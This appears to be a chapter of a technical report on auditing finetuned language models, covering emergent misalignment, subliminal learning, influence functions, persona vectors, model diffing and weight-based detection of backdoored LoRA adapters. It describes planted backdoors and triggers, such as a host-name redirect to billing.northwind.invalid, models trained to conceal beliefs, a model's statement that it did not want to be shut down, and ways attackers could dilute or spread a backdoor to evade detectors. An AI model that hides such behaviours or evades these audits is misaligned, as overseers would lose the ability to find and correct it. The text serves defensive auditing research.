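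Harmless data can have a similar effect. *Position* (2026), a critique of research on misalignment, describes models finetuned on aesthetic preferences and others finetuned on scatological ones. An automated judge rated 5.88 and 4.52 per cent of their coherent answers, respectively, as misaligned, compared with 4.01 per cent in an earlier study of insecure code. These percentages are approximate. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the test questions. Two models with the same rate can also misbehave in different ways.

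The choice of test questions matters most when developers have mixed bad data with good. Dubiński and colleagues tested several such models on ordinary questions and on versions that resembled the bad part of the training data:

| Finetuning data | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions resembling the bad data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% when asked to format answers as Python text |
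| GPT-4o: 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes | 0% | 1.4 to 8.7% on three questions about fishing, seafood or the sea |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near zero | 0.41% when asked to format answers as Python text |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near zero | 7.1% when the question mentioned preparing a class |

The last row qualifies the original control experiment, which seemed to show that an educational request made the data harmless. The third row qualifies a result from Wang and colleagues, who removed nearly all measured misalignment with 120 examples of secure code.

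Reading the data is useful here even though it doesn't predict the outcome. Someone who had noticed the poisonous recipes would know to ask the model about fish, instead of having to guess the subject from the finetuned model alone.

### Preferences passed on through numbers

In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, the training examples look meaningless, so a reader can't see that something is wrong with them, as they could with the insecure code. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. One model, the teacher, receives the instruction "You love owls" and then continues lists of numbers. Given 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, it might write 654, 823, 571, 298 and 436. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers. The researchers then finetune another copy of the same model,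 the student, on the remaining lists. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal, although neither the instruction nor the word "owl" appears in those lists.

Cloud and colleagues' explanation depends on the teacher and student starting from the same weights. The two-weight network from the previous section illustrates the explanation. Training on input A, (1, 0.5), changed its weights from (1, 1) to (1.4, 1.2). Suppose this finetuned network is the teacher, and the student is a fresh copy with weights (1, 1) that trains only on the teacher's output for a different input, (−1, 0). The teacher outputs −1.4 and the student −1. One step at the same learning rate of 0.4 changes the student's weights to (1.16, 1). This raises its output on A from 1.5 to 1.66, so the student has learned part of what the teacher learned about A without seeing A.

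If the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting point by u, the student's first step on an input x is η(u·x)x, where u·x is the overlap between u and x. The overlap of this step with u is η(u·x)², which is never negative, so no input moves the student away from the teacher's update. In a large network this holds only approximately and for small steps. If the two models start from different weights, moving towards the teacher no longer means moving along the update that produced the trait.

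Transfer between different models happens but is usually much weaker. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many pairs of small models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and in those cases they measured how much the student's probability of naming that animal had risen.

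| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among these students (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

A shared starting point therefore strengthens the effect but isn't necessary for it. Some results were also far from the medians. In one case where both the initial weights and the data order differed, the probability rose by 61.1 points.

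Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that telling the teacher to love an animal shifts its activations in a nearly constant direction, and that the student learns to shift its own activations in the same way. When they removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, the student picked up almost none of the preference. Their account also predicts which preferences will transfer. Across 16 animals, a preference usually transferred if adding its direction to the original model made the model name that animal. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the direction had no effect, and the student did not learn the preference.

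### The same data with different training settings

Blank and colleagues saw subliminal learning only with LoRA adapters. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) concluded that LoRA was responsible, because the effect was strongest at middle ranks and disappeared in full finetunes, but it used the same learning rate for every rank. Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank and found the strongest effect at the lowest ranks. On the same kind of data, 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a Qwen model named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time with a rank-1 adapter and 3 per cent of the time after a full finetune. With 500,000 lists, the full finetune also produced a strong preference for cats.

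Feng and colleagues suggest that the preference is a simple way to fit the data. A full finetune on a small dataset can memorise the lists instead, but restricting the update or adding new examples makes memorising harder. Whatever the reason, a data review has to include the training method, because a dataset that has no effect in a full finetune may have a strong effect in an adapter.

The test prompt also affects whether a learned preference shows up. Nief and colleagues finetuned a student model on numbers generated by a teacher model that preferred wolves, using an opening instruction that called the student ChatGPT. A student with a rank-8 adapter mentioned wolves in 97.9 per cent of its answers about animals when tested with the same instruction, but in 0.9 per cent when the instruction called it Qwen. Feng and colleagues found students that rarely named the teacher's preferred animal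 when asked for a favourite but mentioned it in answers to everyday questions.

Cleaning the data does not reliably remove the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers within each answer destroyed it. But when Tang and colleagues replaced every number with a random one, keeping only how often each number occurred, students of three Pythia models still acquired 40 to 92 per cent of the original preference, and students of four OLMo models acquired 5 to 36 per cent.

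Ordinary text can carry hidden preferences too. In phantom transfer, a teacher model that favours, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday requests, and a second model removes every answer that seems to show this preference. The preference still passes to the student, even when the student belongs to a different model family. According to Feng and colleagues, later work found subtle traces of the preference that people and models can often recognise, so reading the data more closely may help in this case. In another method, the teacher chooses from existing pairs of answers instead of writing its own. The preference is then in the teacher's choices, so it may not appear in any sentence of the resulting dataset.

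Most of these experiments involve simple preferences, such as a favourite animal. However, *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work in which backdoors also transferred this way, and a backdoor would matter more to a reviewer than a simple preference.

### Estimating the influence of each example

If a finetuned model has already misbehaved, a reviewer can work backwards to the examples responsible, which researchers call training data attribution. The direct method is to remove one example, repeat the training and compare the two models. For 6,000 examples, that would take 6,000 training runs. Influence functions, which come from statistics in the 1970s, estimate the result without retraining. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the formula

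influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

- θ is the list of all the trained weights.
- z is the training example.
- f is the quantity to explain, such as the logit of a harmful answer, and ∇f(θ) lists how fast f rises as each weight increases.
- L(z, θ) is the loss on the example, and ∇L(z, θ) is its gradient.
- H is the Hessian, a table of how quickly each entry in the gradient of the average training loss changes as each weight changes. Its inverse, H⁻¹, converts a push from one example into the distance the weights would move before the other examples balanced it.

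Dividing the influence by the number of training examples estimates how much f would change if one more copy of z were added. Removing a copy reverses the sign of the estimate.

Suppose a network has one weight, w, and outputs 2w. Three training examples have targets 2, 4 and 6, and each loss is half the squared error. Training settles at w = 2, with an output of 4. Now suppose a fourth example is added, with target 12. Its gradient is 2 × (4 − 12) = −16, ∇f is 2, and H is 4. The influence on the output is therefore −2 × ¼ × (−16) = 8, and dividing by the three original examples gives an estimated rise of 2.67. Retraining on all four examples would raise the output by 2, from 4 to 6. The estimate is too high because the formula extends a straight line from the current weights, while the true effect levels off.

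For a large model, the main difficulty is the size of H, which has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 8 billion weights has an H with 64 billion billion entries. The formula also assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Developers usually stop earlier, and many different sets may fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse.

Grosse and colleagues replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse once a small number is added along its diagonal. They treated each layer separately and approximated its part of the matrix by combining two much smaller matrices. They multiplied ∇f by the inverse first so that they could reuse the result for every training example. These steps let them study models with up to 52 billion weights, though they covered only the MLP layers and part of the training text. They estimated how the finished model would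 respond to a small nudge, which may differ from the result of retraining from the start.

Researchers tested which training texts had most influenced an AI assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts only shared words with the statement, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top text was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer called Hal is reluctant to part from its crew. Influence was usually spread over many texts, so there may be no single example for a reviewer to find.

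Grosse and colleagues studied models before finetuning, and later results on finetuned models are mixed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing examples or changing their importance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25, a search method that matches words, beats gradient-based attribution on some tests and loses on others. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that because the methods can disagree, someone could choose the one that supports a convenient conclusion. For example, a developer accused of using certain documents might report only the method that assigns those documents little influence.

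### Predicting a trait before training

Chen and colleagues proposed a faster approach in 2025, based on persona vectors. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy (excessive flattery). One way to find such a direction is to average the activations when the model has been told to show the trait and subtract the average when it has not. To score a training example, software then compares the example's answer with the one the base model would have given:

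projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)].

Here v is the persona vector, x is the request, y is the answer in the training data, y′ is the base model's own answer, and a(x, y) is the model's activation for that request and answer. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8), a(x, y) = (3, 2) and a(x, y′) = (1, 1). The difference between the activations is (2, 1), and the score is its projection onto v, 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. Training on an answer with a high score is likely to push the model towards the trait. The calculation needs only the base model, so a developer can do it before finetuning.

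*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with influence functions and two others. The paper's own method, also called Concept Influence, uses the influence formula with the activation along the persona vector as f. The vector filter scores only v · a(x, y), leaving out the base model's answer. The times below are for 1,000 examples and don't include preparing the inverse Hessian for the first two methods.

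| Method | Time |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | 142 seconds |
| Vector filter | 57 seconds |

The researchers tested the scores on four datasets: misaligned opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code and faulty solutions to school mathematics problems. Half of each dataset was harmless. They removed the highest-scoring examples, finetuned a new model on the rest, and had another model rate how evil its answers were. This test is more convincing than a list of plausible-looking examples because it checks whether the examples affect the trait. Removing the highest-scoring examples generally lowered the rating substantially, and training only on them raised it. For insecure code, training on the full dataset gave a rating of about 1 out of 100, while training on a selected subset gave about ten times that.

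Concept Influence worked best on all four datasets. The projection difference did well when the bad data resembled the trait, as with medical advice and opinions, but it was less reliable for the mathematics mistakes, where the vector filter sometimes failed completely. The base model does not represent a wrong step in a sum as evil, even if training on thousands of such steps makes the model worse. The methods that need less compute are therefore weakest in the cases where a human reader would also need the most help.

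On real data, the vector filter worked best. Kowal and colleagues finetuned a Qwen model on a public collection of conversations, some of them toxic. This raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. When they trained on only the 5 per cent of examples that the filter scored as safest, the instruction score still reached 67, while the evil rating rose only to 0.8.

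All these trait scores require someone to choose which trait to look for, and a test for evil may not detect a preference for owls. If a reviewer suspects a particular trait, even lists of numbers may contain usable evidence. Blank and colleagues found that adding a trait's direction to a model's activations helped the model predict numbers it had written under that trait's influence. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* also cites a method that recovers the teacher's trait from the training data by searching for a suitable prompt.

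### When the data is missing

People who reuse an update often never receive the data it was trained on. A LoRA adapter file doesn't include the training examples. Federated learning and FlexOlmo exist partly to keep data private, and a hospital can't hand over patient records so that outsiders can check its update for emergent misalignment.

Even when a publisher supplies a dataset, the recipient has to trust that it is complete. If someone removes the 300 poisonous recipes from a set of 6,000, the remaining 5,700 will look ordinary. Repeating the finetuning could reveal the omission, but only if the recipient also has the base model and the training settings, and can tell the effect of the missing recipes from the normal variation between training runs.

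A recipient without the training data can still examine the base model and the update. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* reports that researchers identified a student model's hidden preference from its LoRA update alone, using word directions they calculated from the base model.

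## Comparing the model before and after training

Anyone who has both the base model and the finetuned one can run them on the same text and compare the results, even without the training data. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers what changed in a new version of a program. As Anthropic points out, if an update changes 50 lines of a million-line program, a programmer can review those 50 instead of reading the whole program.

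Finetuning can change nearly all of a neural network's weights, so a list of the changes would not help much. Researchers instead compare how the model processes the same input before and after training. The simplest methods need only the logits. Others compare activations, the features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from them, or individual neurons, which requires access to both models' internals.

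### Tokens that became more likely

The obvious comparison is to ask both models the same questions and read the answers. But an answer contains only the tokens that the program picked, and finetuning also shifts the scores of all the others. Suppose a developer finetunes a model on documents about baking cakes, and both versions then read "The train arrived at the". Their logits for four possible next tokens might be:

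| Next token | Base model | Finetuned model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| station | 8.0 | 8.1 | +0.1 |
| platform | 7.0 | 6.9 | −0.1 |
| cake | −3.0 | −1.0 | +2.0 |
| bakery | −4.0 | −2.5 | +1.5 |

If no other tokens were possible, the finetuning would have raised the probability of "cake" from about 1 in 82,000 to 1 in 12,000. Someone reading the model's answers would be very unlikely to notice this change, but "cake" has the largest difference in the table.

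Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, search for such tokens systematically. For every possible next token after a text x, their method calculates

Δ(x) = ℓ_finetuned(x) − ℓ_base(x),

where ℓ is the token's logit. With the recommended settings, it does this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 random web texts. At each of these 30,000 positions, it lists the 100 tokens with the largest increases, and then it counts how many lists each token is on. If the lists were random, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 would be on about 0.1 per cent of them. A token that is on 10 per cent is probably there because of the finetuning, even if none of the texts has anything to do with the subject.

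The main example is a test model, one that researchers train to have a known behaviour so that they can score methods for finding it. This one learned false baking advice from invented documents, such as using frozen butter and baking at 450 degrees. "Technique" was on 20.1 per cent of its lists and "professionalism" on 17.4 per cent, and "Precision" and "Frozen" were also among the top 20 tokens. These words suggest some kind of professional instructions, but the English words in the top 20 do not include "cake", and a single token cannot express a false claim. Someone would still have to question the model to find out what it now recommends.

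Kocher and colleagues therefore gave the top tokens to an AI agent that could also question both models, and another AI model graded the agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. They tested versions of a small Qwen model trained on the cake documents alone and on mixtures with up to twice as much ordinary text. For every mixture, Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on activations, and the agent received higher grades. But the ordinary text often raised the scores of pornographic words too, perhaps because web text contains a lot of slang and vulgar language. A reviewer who saw those words first could misjudge the purpose of the update.

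Diff Mining also worked on a model that had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. Its top 20 tokens included "cats", "kitten" and "furry", which nobody could have found by reading the numbers. For a Llama model trained on another model's written reasoning, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay", which reflect a way of writing rather than a subject.

A single list becomes confusing if the finetuning covered several subjects. To separate them, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation. They arranged the largest logit increases in a table M, with a row for each position in the texts and a column for each token, and approximated the table as a product of two smaller ones,

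M ≈ WH.

Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and each row of W gives the strength of each topic at one position. Suppose the columns are "cake", "oven", "code" and "script", and the increases at three positions are (4, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 3) and (4, 2, 3, 3). The two topics (4, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 3) account for all three rows, because the third row is their sum.

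The researchers tried this on a model trained on false facts about both cakes and code comments, and asked for five topics. One was about baking, in English and Chinese. Another was about programming, though it also included the word "Cake". A third was almost entirely word fragments in capitals, which came from the headings of the invented documents.

A harder test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 false beliefs about reward models, which are networks that score another model's answers during training. One was that reward models prefer recipes that contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of them, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language. The beliefs it detected varied with the text used. With multilingual text, it found colour words, which matched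 a belief about answers in Spanish, and with school mathematics problems it found "odds".

Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without the list would see "JavaScript" but not know the belief was about semicolons. The tokens are useful mainly as subjects to ask the model about, and the researchers recommend the method as a first step in an audit.

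Another technique, logit diff amplification, adds a multiple of the difference to the finetuned model's logits before the program picks each token, so that rare behaviours become more common. In the example about the train, adding five times the difference would raise "cake" from −1 to 9, above "station" at 8.6. The model would write that the train arrived at the cake, which reveals the finetuning but makes no sense. According to Kocher and colleagues, the technique's main difficulty is that a faint change may need so much amplification that the text becomes incoherent.

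### The average shift in activations

The earlier method in that comparison was the Activation Difference Lens. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and finetuned models on 10,000 ordinary texts and recorded a middle layer's activations for each of the first five tokens. For each of the five positions, they subtracted the base model's activations, h_base, from the finetuned model's, h_finetuned, and averaged the result over all the texts:

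δ = average of (h_finetuned − h_base).

Averaging removes changes that depend on the particular text. If three texts give differences of (2, 3), (2, −3) and (2, 0), the average is (2, 0), which is the part they have in common.

The average is a list of numbers, so the researchers used two methods to turn it into words. In the first, called Patchscope, they gave the model a prompt that repeated words in pairs, inserted a multiple of δ as the activation for the last token, and recorded which words the model predicted next. In the second, they added a multiple of δ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model with the hidden preference for cats wrote about cat coffee, and a model finetuned on risky financial advice recommended high-growth stocks.

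Tests of the Activation Difference Lens used 33 models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six concealed a word in a guessing game, and one preferred cats. AI agents tried to work out what each model had learned, and another AI model graded their conclusions from 1 to 5. Some agents received the lens's results, while others received only the models' ordinary answers to the same requests. Most agents could also send a limited number of prompts to both the original and the trained model.

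| What the agent had | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The activation differences clearly helped, but the standard for a grade of 2 was low. For a model with false facts, the agent only had to identify the general subject, such as baking. For a model trained on bad advice, it had to either identify the subject or recognise that the advice was bad. Without any prompts, the agent reliably noticed something wrong with the training data or the behaviour in only three of those six models. A reviewer using this method could therefore learn that an update is about medicine without learning that its advice is dangerous.

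Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. All the training documents had the same subject, so the model could lower its loss by representing that subject even when processing unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the part of the finetuned model's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the base model's activation. For example, if an activation has two numbers, δ points along the first, and the activations are (3, 1) before finetuning and (5, 2) after, the edited activation is (3, 2).

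This edit made all three models worse at predicting the finetuning documents. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the traces were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse at it, but replacing unrelated directions harmed it about as much, so its result is inconclusive.

### Why narrow test models are too easy

Adding more varied data weakened the traces, as expected if they come from training on a single subject. Mixing 4,000 ordinary texts into 40,000 documents about false facts made the traces much fainter. With equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces vanished even with the smaller addition, but the model also learned the false facts less well. The other two models lost much less of what they were supposed to learn, so an update can keep most of its effect while becoming much harder to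 detect.

Developers often finetune models on varied data. Chat tuning, which turns a model that merely continues text into an assistant, covers many subjects and tasks, and Minder and colleagues found few or no traces of it. Models adapted to a particular field fell in between, with partly detectable traces. The researchers conclude that narrowly trained models may be unrealistically easy test cases, and they warn against using them to stand in for broader finetuning. The 91 per cent success rate is therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a typical new release.

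In another experiment, they compared models finetuned on false facts with versions from before chat tuning, so the difference included the effects of both kinds of training. The agents still did about as well. Finetuning on a single subject had a clearer effect on the average activations than all of chat tuning.

Minder and colleagues recommend that people who build test models mix in as much unrelated text as they can without losing the intended behaviour. An attacker could do the same to make a harmful update harder to find. Diff Mining works better on such mixtures, which is a good reason to try it first. Extra clean data does not necessarily make an update safer. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) created backdoors by adding clean examples to poisoned data that had little effect on its own.

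### Features that only one model has

An average over all texts can hide a change that affects only certain inputs, such as a new way of refusing requests. Sparse autoencoders can help because they split each activation into separate features. But an autoencoder trained on the base model and another trained on the finetuned model might learn different features, even where the models are the same.

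A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this by learning one list for both models. Each feature has a single activation, fⱼ, but two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations:

h_base ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base), and h_finetuned ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(finetuned).

If only the finetuned model represents a concept, that feature's direction in the base model should have a length of zero. Researchers can look for new concepts by comparing the lengths of each feature's directions in the two models.

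In 2025, some of the researchers who developed the Activation Difference Lens tried this on Google's Gemma 2 2B before and after chat tuning. The crosscoder produced thousands of features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them looked like noise. The researchers then measured how much each feature contributed to each model's activations and found that most of these features were present in both models at different strengths.

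The penalty that crosscoders used to limit the number of active features could make an old concept look new. The penalty was proportional to the features' total strength. Suppose it is 0.2 per unit of strength, and the base model represents a concept at a strength of only 0.1. Including the concept adds a penalty of 0.02, while leaving it out adds a squared error of 0.1² = 0.01. Training therefore sets the concept's direction in the base model to zero, as if the base model had never represented it.

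The penalty also did not favor one shared feature over two separate ones. A shared feature with a strength of 1 in each model adds as much to the penalty as a base-only feature and a chat-only feature with a strength of 1 each. A concept that had not changed could therefore appear as one lost feature and one gained feature.

The researchers fixed both problems by replacing the penalty with a rule that keeps only a set number of the strongest features. The false differences disappeared, and the chat-only features that remained were easy to interpret. Some responded to requests the model should refuse, and others to false statements by the user or personal questions about the model's experiences.

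Even the corrected crosscoder favours shared features, because each one helps to reconstruct the activations of both models. The researchers therefore also trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the differences, h_finetuned − h_base, so that it had to represent only the change. To compare the methods, they fed the base model's activations into the later layers of the chat model, which moved its predictions away from normal. They then added each method's reconstruction of the missing difference.

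The crosscoder closed 60 per cent of the gap, and the autoencoder trained on differences closed 88 per cent. When the researchers added only the part of the difference that the crosscoder missed, that also closed 60 per cent. The two 60 per cent figures need not add up to 100, because the later layers do not respond in proportion. The crosscoder evidently missed much of what made the chat model behave differently, though this result comes from one small model.

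In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take a sparse autoencoder trained on the base model, finetune it to fit the finetuned model and its data, and look at which features changed. Starting from the base model's features helps because people may already have labelled them. But new text can change an autoencoder's features even if the model stays the same, so a reviewer has to separate the effect of the text from the effect of the model update. Bricken and colleagues describe their results as preliminary.

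OpenAI's researchers kept the list of features fixed. They selected the features whose activations differed most before and after harmful finetuning, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) explain in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. This led them to the feature for morally questionable characters, which helps cause emergent misalignment. A similar attempt on Gemma's chat tuning found nothing interpretable, perhaps because the autoencoder was too small or because chat tuning changed too much at once.

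### Comparing neuron by neuron

Crosscoders and autoencoders are extra networks that must be trained, and they introduce their own errors. Neurons are already part of the model, and finetuning does not renumber them, so a reviewer can directly compare neuron 2760 in layer 28 before and after finetuning.

Shone and Dunlap did this with test models for backdoors, emergent misalignment and subliminal learning. They worked out what a neuron does from the passages that activate it most, automated descriptions, and the tokens its output makes more likely. They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining, the original training on large amounts of text.

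An update could reuse a neuron by changing when it is active, without changing its output weights. Suppose the output weights are (2, 1), and the neuron's activation for some input rises from 0.5 to 3. Its contribution to the residual stream grows from (1, 0.5) to (6, 3) but points in the same direction. If the neuron made "John" more likely before, it still does, and the reviewer only has to find out why it has become more active.

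If finetuning generally reuses existing neurons, people could label the neurons of a popular base model once and apply the labels to thousands of finetuned versions. Minder and colleagues cite several earlier studies that similarly found that finetuning mostly adjusts existing abilities instead of creating new ones. However, Shone and Dunlap's evidence comes from test models with specific planted behaviours, and broad finetuning may change neurons in less tidy ways.

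The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the finetuned models. In another case study, Shone and Dunlap examined published models that had undergone "unlearning", training meant to make them forget hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. A reviewer who compares only the models' answers on a cybersecurity test cannot tell whether a low score means that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped using it. Most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, sometimes through a mechanism that resembled a backdoor.

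### The right base model and the right inputs

All these methods subtract the base model in some way, so they can't reveal a fault the base model already had. If the base model and the finetuned model both give a harmful answer a logit of 5, the difference is 0. A reviewer therefore needs a base model they have separate reasons to trust.

The comparison also has to use the base model that the developer started from. If an adapter's description names the wrong version, the comparison will include every difference between the two versions, and a small change may be impossible to pick out. Diff Mining also requires both models to divide text into the same tokens. Anthropic has extended model diffing to models that are not versions of each other, but such a comparison can't isolate the effect of one update.

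The comparison also needs inputs that reveal the change. A backdoor that responds to one phrase may have almost no effect on the logits or activations for other text. If that phrase occurs in one web text in a million, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it, and a reviewer would need nearly 700,000 texts for an even chance. The search is easier if the reviewer knows what the update is for and can choose texts on that subject and in the languages that users will write in. The weights differ whether or not anyone supplies the trigger, and some methods examine them without running the model.

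## Reading an update from its weights

A test reveals a backdoor only if the input contains the trigger, but the weights that produce it are always in the file. Suppose an update multiplies one incoming activation by 5 and adds the result to the logit of a harmful token, and this activation is 0 unless the prompt contains the attacker's phrase. On any other prompt the update adds 5 × 0 = 0, so the finetuned model behaves exactly like its base. Subtracting the old weights from the new ones would still show the 5.

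Reading the weights would also let a site that hosts hundreds of thousands of adapters screen them without choosing prompts or running strangers' software. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) also cites a 2024 result that an attacker can use cryptography to build a backdoor whose trigger no efficient search can find. It is hard, though, to recognise the 5 among millions of other changed numbers, most of which harmless training would also have changed.

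### Twenty statistics and a verdict

One idea is that a backdoor may give the update an unusual shape. Each component in the singular value decomposition of ΔW has a strength σ, called its singular value. A rule such as "when this phrase appears, write that word" is simple, so training might store it in one strong component, while ordinary training on varied tasks spreads the change over many. Two statistics measure this. The energy share is the strongest component's part of the total, and the entropy measures how evenly the total is spread:

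E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)

H = −Σ πₖ log πₖ, where πₖ = σₖ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ).

Two rank-4 updates with the same total strength can differ a great deal:

| Singular values | Energy share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 9, 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) added three more statistics: the largest singular value, the overall size of ΔW, and its kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest. The researchers calculated all five for each of the four weight matrices in one attention layer, which gave 20 numbers per adapter. Using 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters, they fitted a simple formula that weights and adds these numbers, then converts the sum to a probability that an adapter is poisoned.

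They did this separately for a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model, each with 2 to 3 billion weights. For each model, the detector then correctly classified all 50 new clean adapters and all 50 new poisoned ones. Because each test included only 50 clean adapters, the actual false alarm rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

The poisoned adapters also responded to only two triggers, the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:", and the detector had learned from adapters with the same two. The most informative statistic was the energy share for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and entropy for Gemma, so screening adapters for another base model requires a new set of labelled examples. The researchers also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. An attacker who did could try to spread the backdoor over more components.

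Kabra and colleagues show that such statistics can do badly on unfamiliar attacks. They planted four kinds of backdoor in tiny transformers with about 2,000 weights, and measured how often a statistic ranked a random backdoored network above a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5. A statistic based on the attention matrices scored 0.93 on the backdoor it suited best, but 0.52 on one that mostly bypassed attention and 0.45 on a deliberately faint one.

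They also trained a language model to answer questions about the raw weights, such as whether a network had any dead neurons. The model had seen only harmless abnormalities in training, yet it scored between 0.74 and 0.89 on all four kinds of backdoor. At a setting that caught 94 per cent of the most detectable kind of backdoor, it also flagged 20 per cent of the clean networks.

Singular values can also help if the model can be run. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes keeping only the strongest component of each weight difference. The method was tested on models from AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to conceal a behaviour. It improved substantially on earlier methods for models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents, but helped little with models trained on example conversations. It would work if the strongest component held the hidden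 behaviour and weaker ones held the training to conceal it, though there is no obvious reason why gradient descent would separate the two so neatly.

### From a weight change to a sentence about host names

A detector that outputs only "poisoned" doesn't take into account what the update was for. A narrow change that a customer asked for can look just as concentrated as a backdoor. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) therefore gives the reviewer, a large language model, a few sentences on what the update is supposed to change. The reviewer has to find anything security-relevant that this brief doesn't cover.

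In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a language model the weights and let it write its own analysis code. The model picked the backdoored one in all 17 pairs when it could compare a backdoored update with a clean version of the same finetune, but it flagged only 2 of 17 when it judged updates one at a time. It often found the changed output but did not call it a backdoor without the trigger.

The new study used Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that Bulut had first finetuned to write code. Under the brief, an update should make the model better at writing code for web requests without changing where the requests go. With a poisoned update, a request meant for billing.northwind.test goes to billing.northwind.invalid if the task mentions a project name such as "the Beech trial". In a real attack, the new address could belong to someone collecting the data.

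A fixed script compares the weights and writes a page with 80 rows. On one poisoned update's page, row 41 comes about as follows:

1. The script takes the token "test", which ends every host name in six example tasks. The model stores this token as a list of 640 numbers.
2. It feeds the list to the last MLP layer, once with the old weights and once with the new ones, and subtracts the old output from the new output.
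3. It scores the difference against each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products. If the difference were (0, 2), a token stored as (0.1, 1) would score 2 and a token stored as (1, 0) would score 0.
4. It converts the scores to standard deviations above the average. "invalid" comes first with 9.0, and the next four places go to other forms of the same word, such as one with a capital letter.
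5. It repeats the calculation for 22 clean finetunes. None of them has "invalid" among its top five tokens at this point.

The row therefore means that when the model is about to write "test", the update raises the score of "invalid". This approximation does not require running any text through either model, but it leaves out the rest of the prompt, which would also affect a real activation at that point.

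The sign of the backdoor is that the word "invalid" rises at the end of a host name, not the size of its score. "invalid" is 9.9 standard deviations above its usual score in the clean finetunes, but when Bulut compared the clean finetunes with one another, their top rows had values between 5.8 and 14.2. Most of the other rows contain punctuation and bits of code, so someone still has to notice the row for "invalid".

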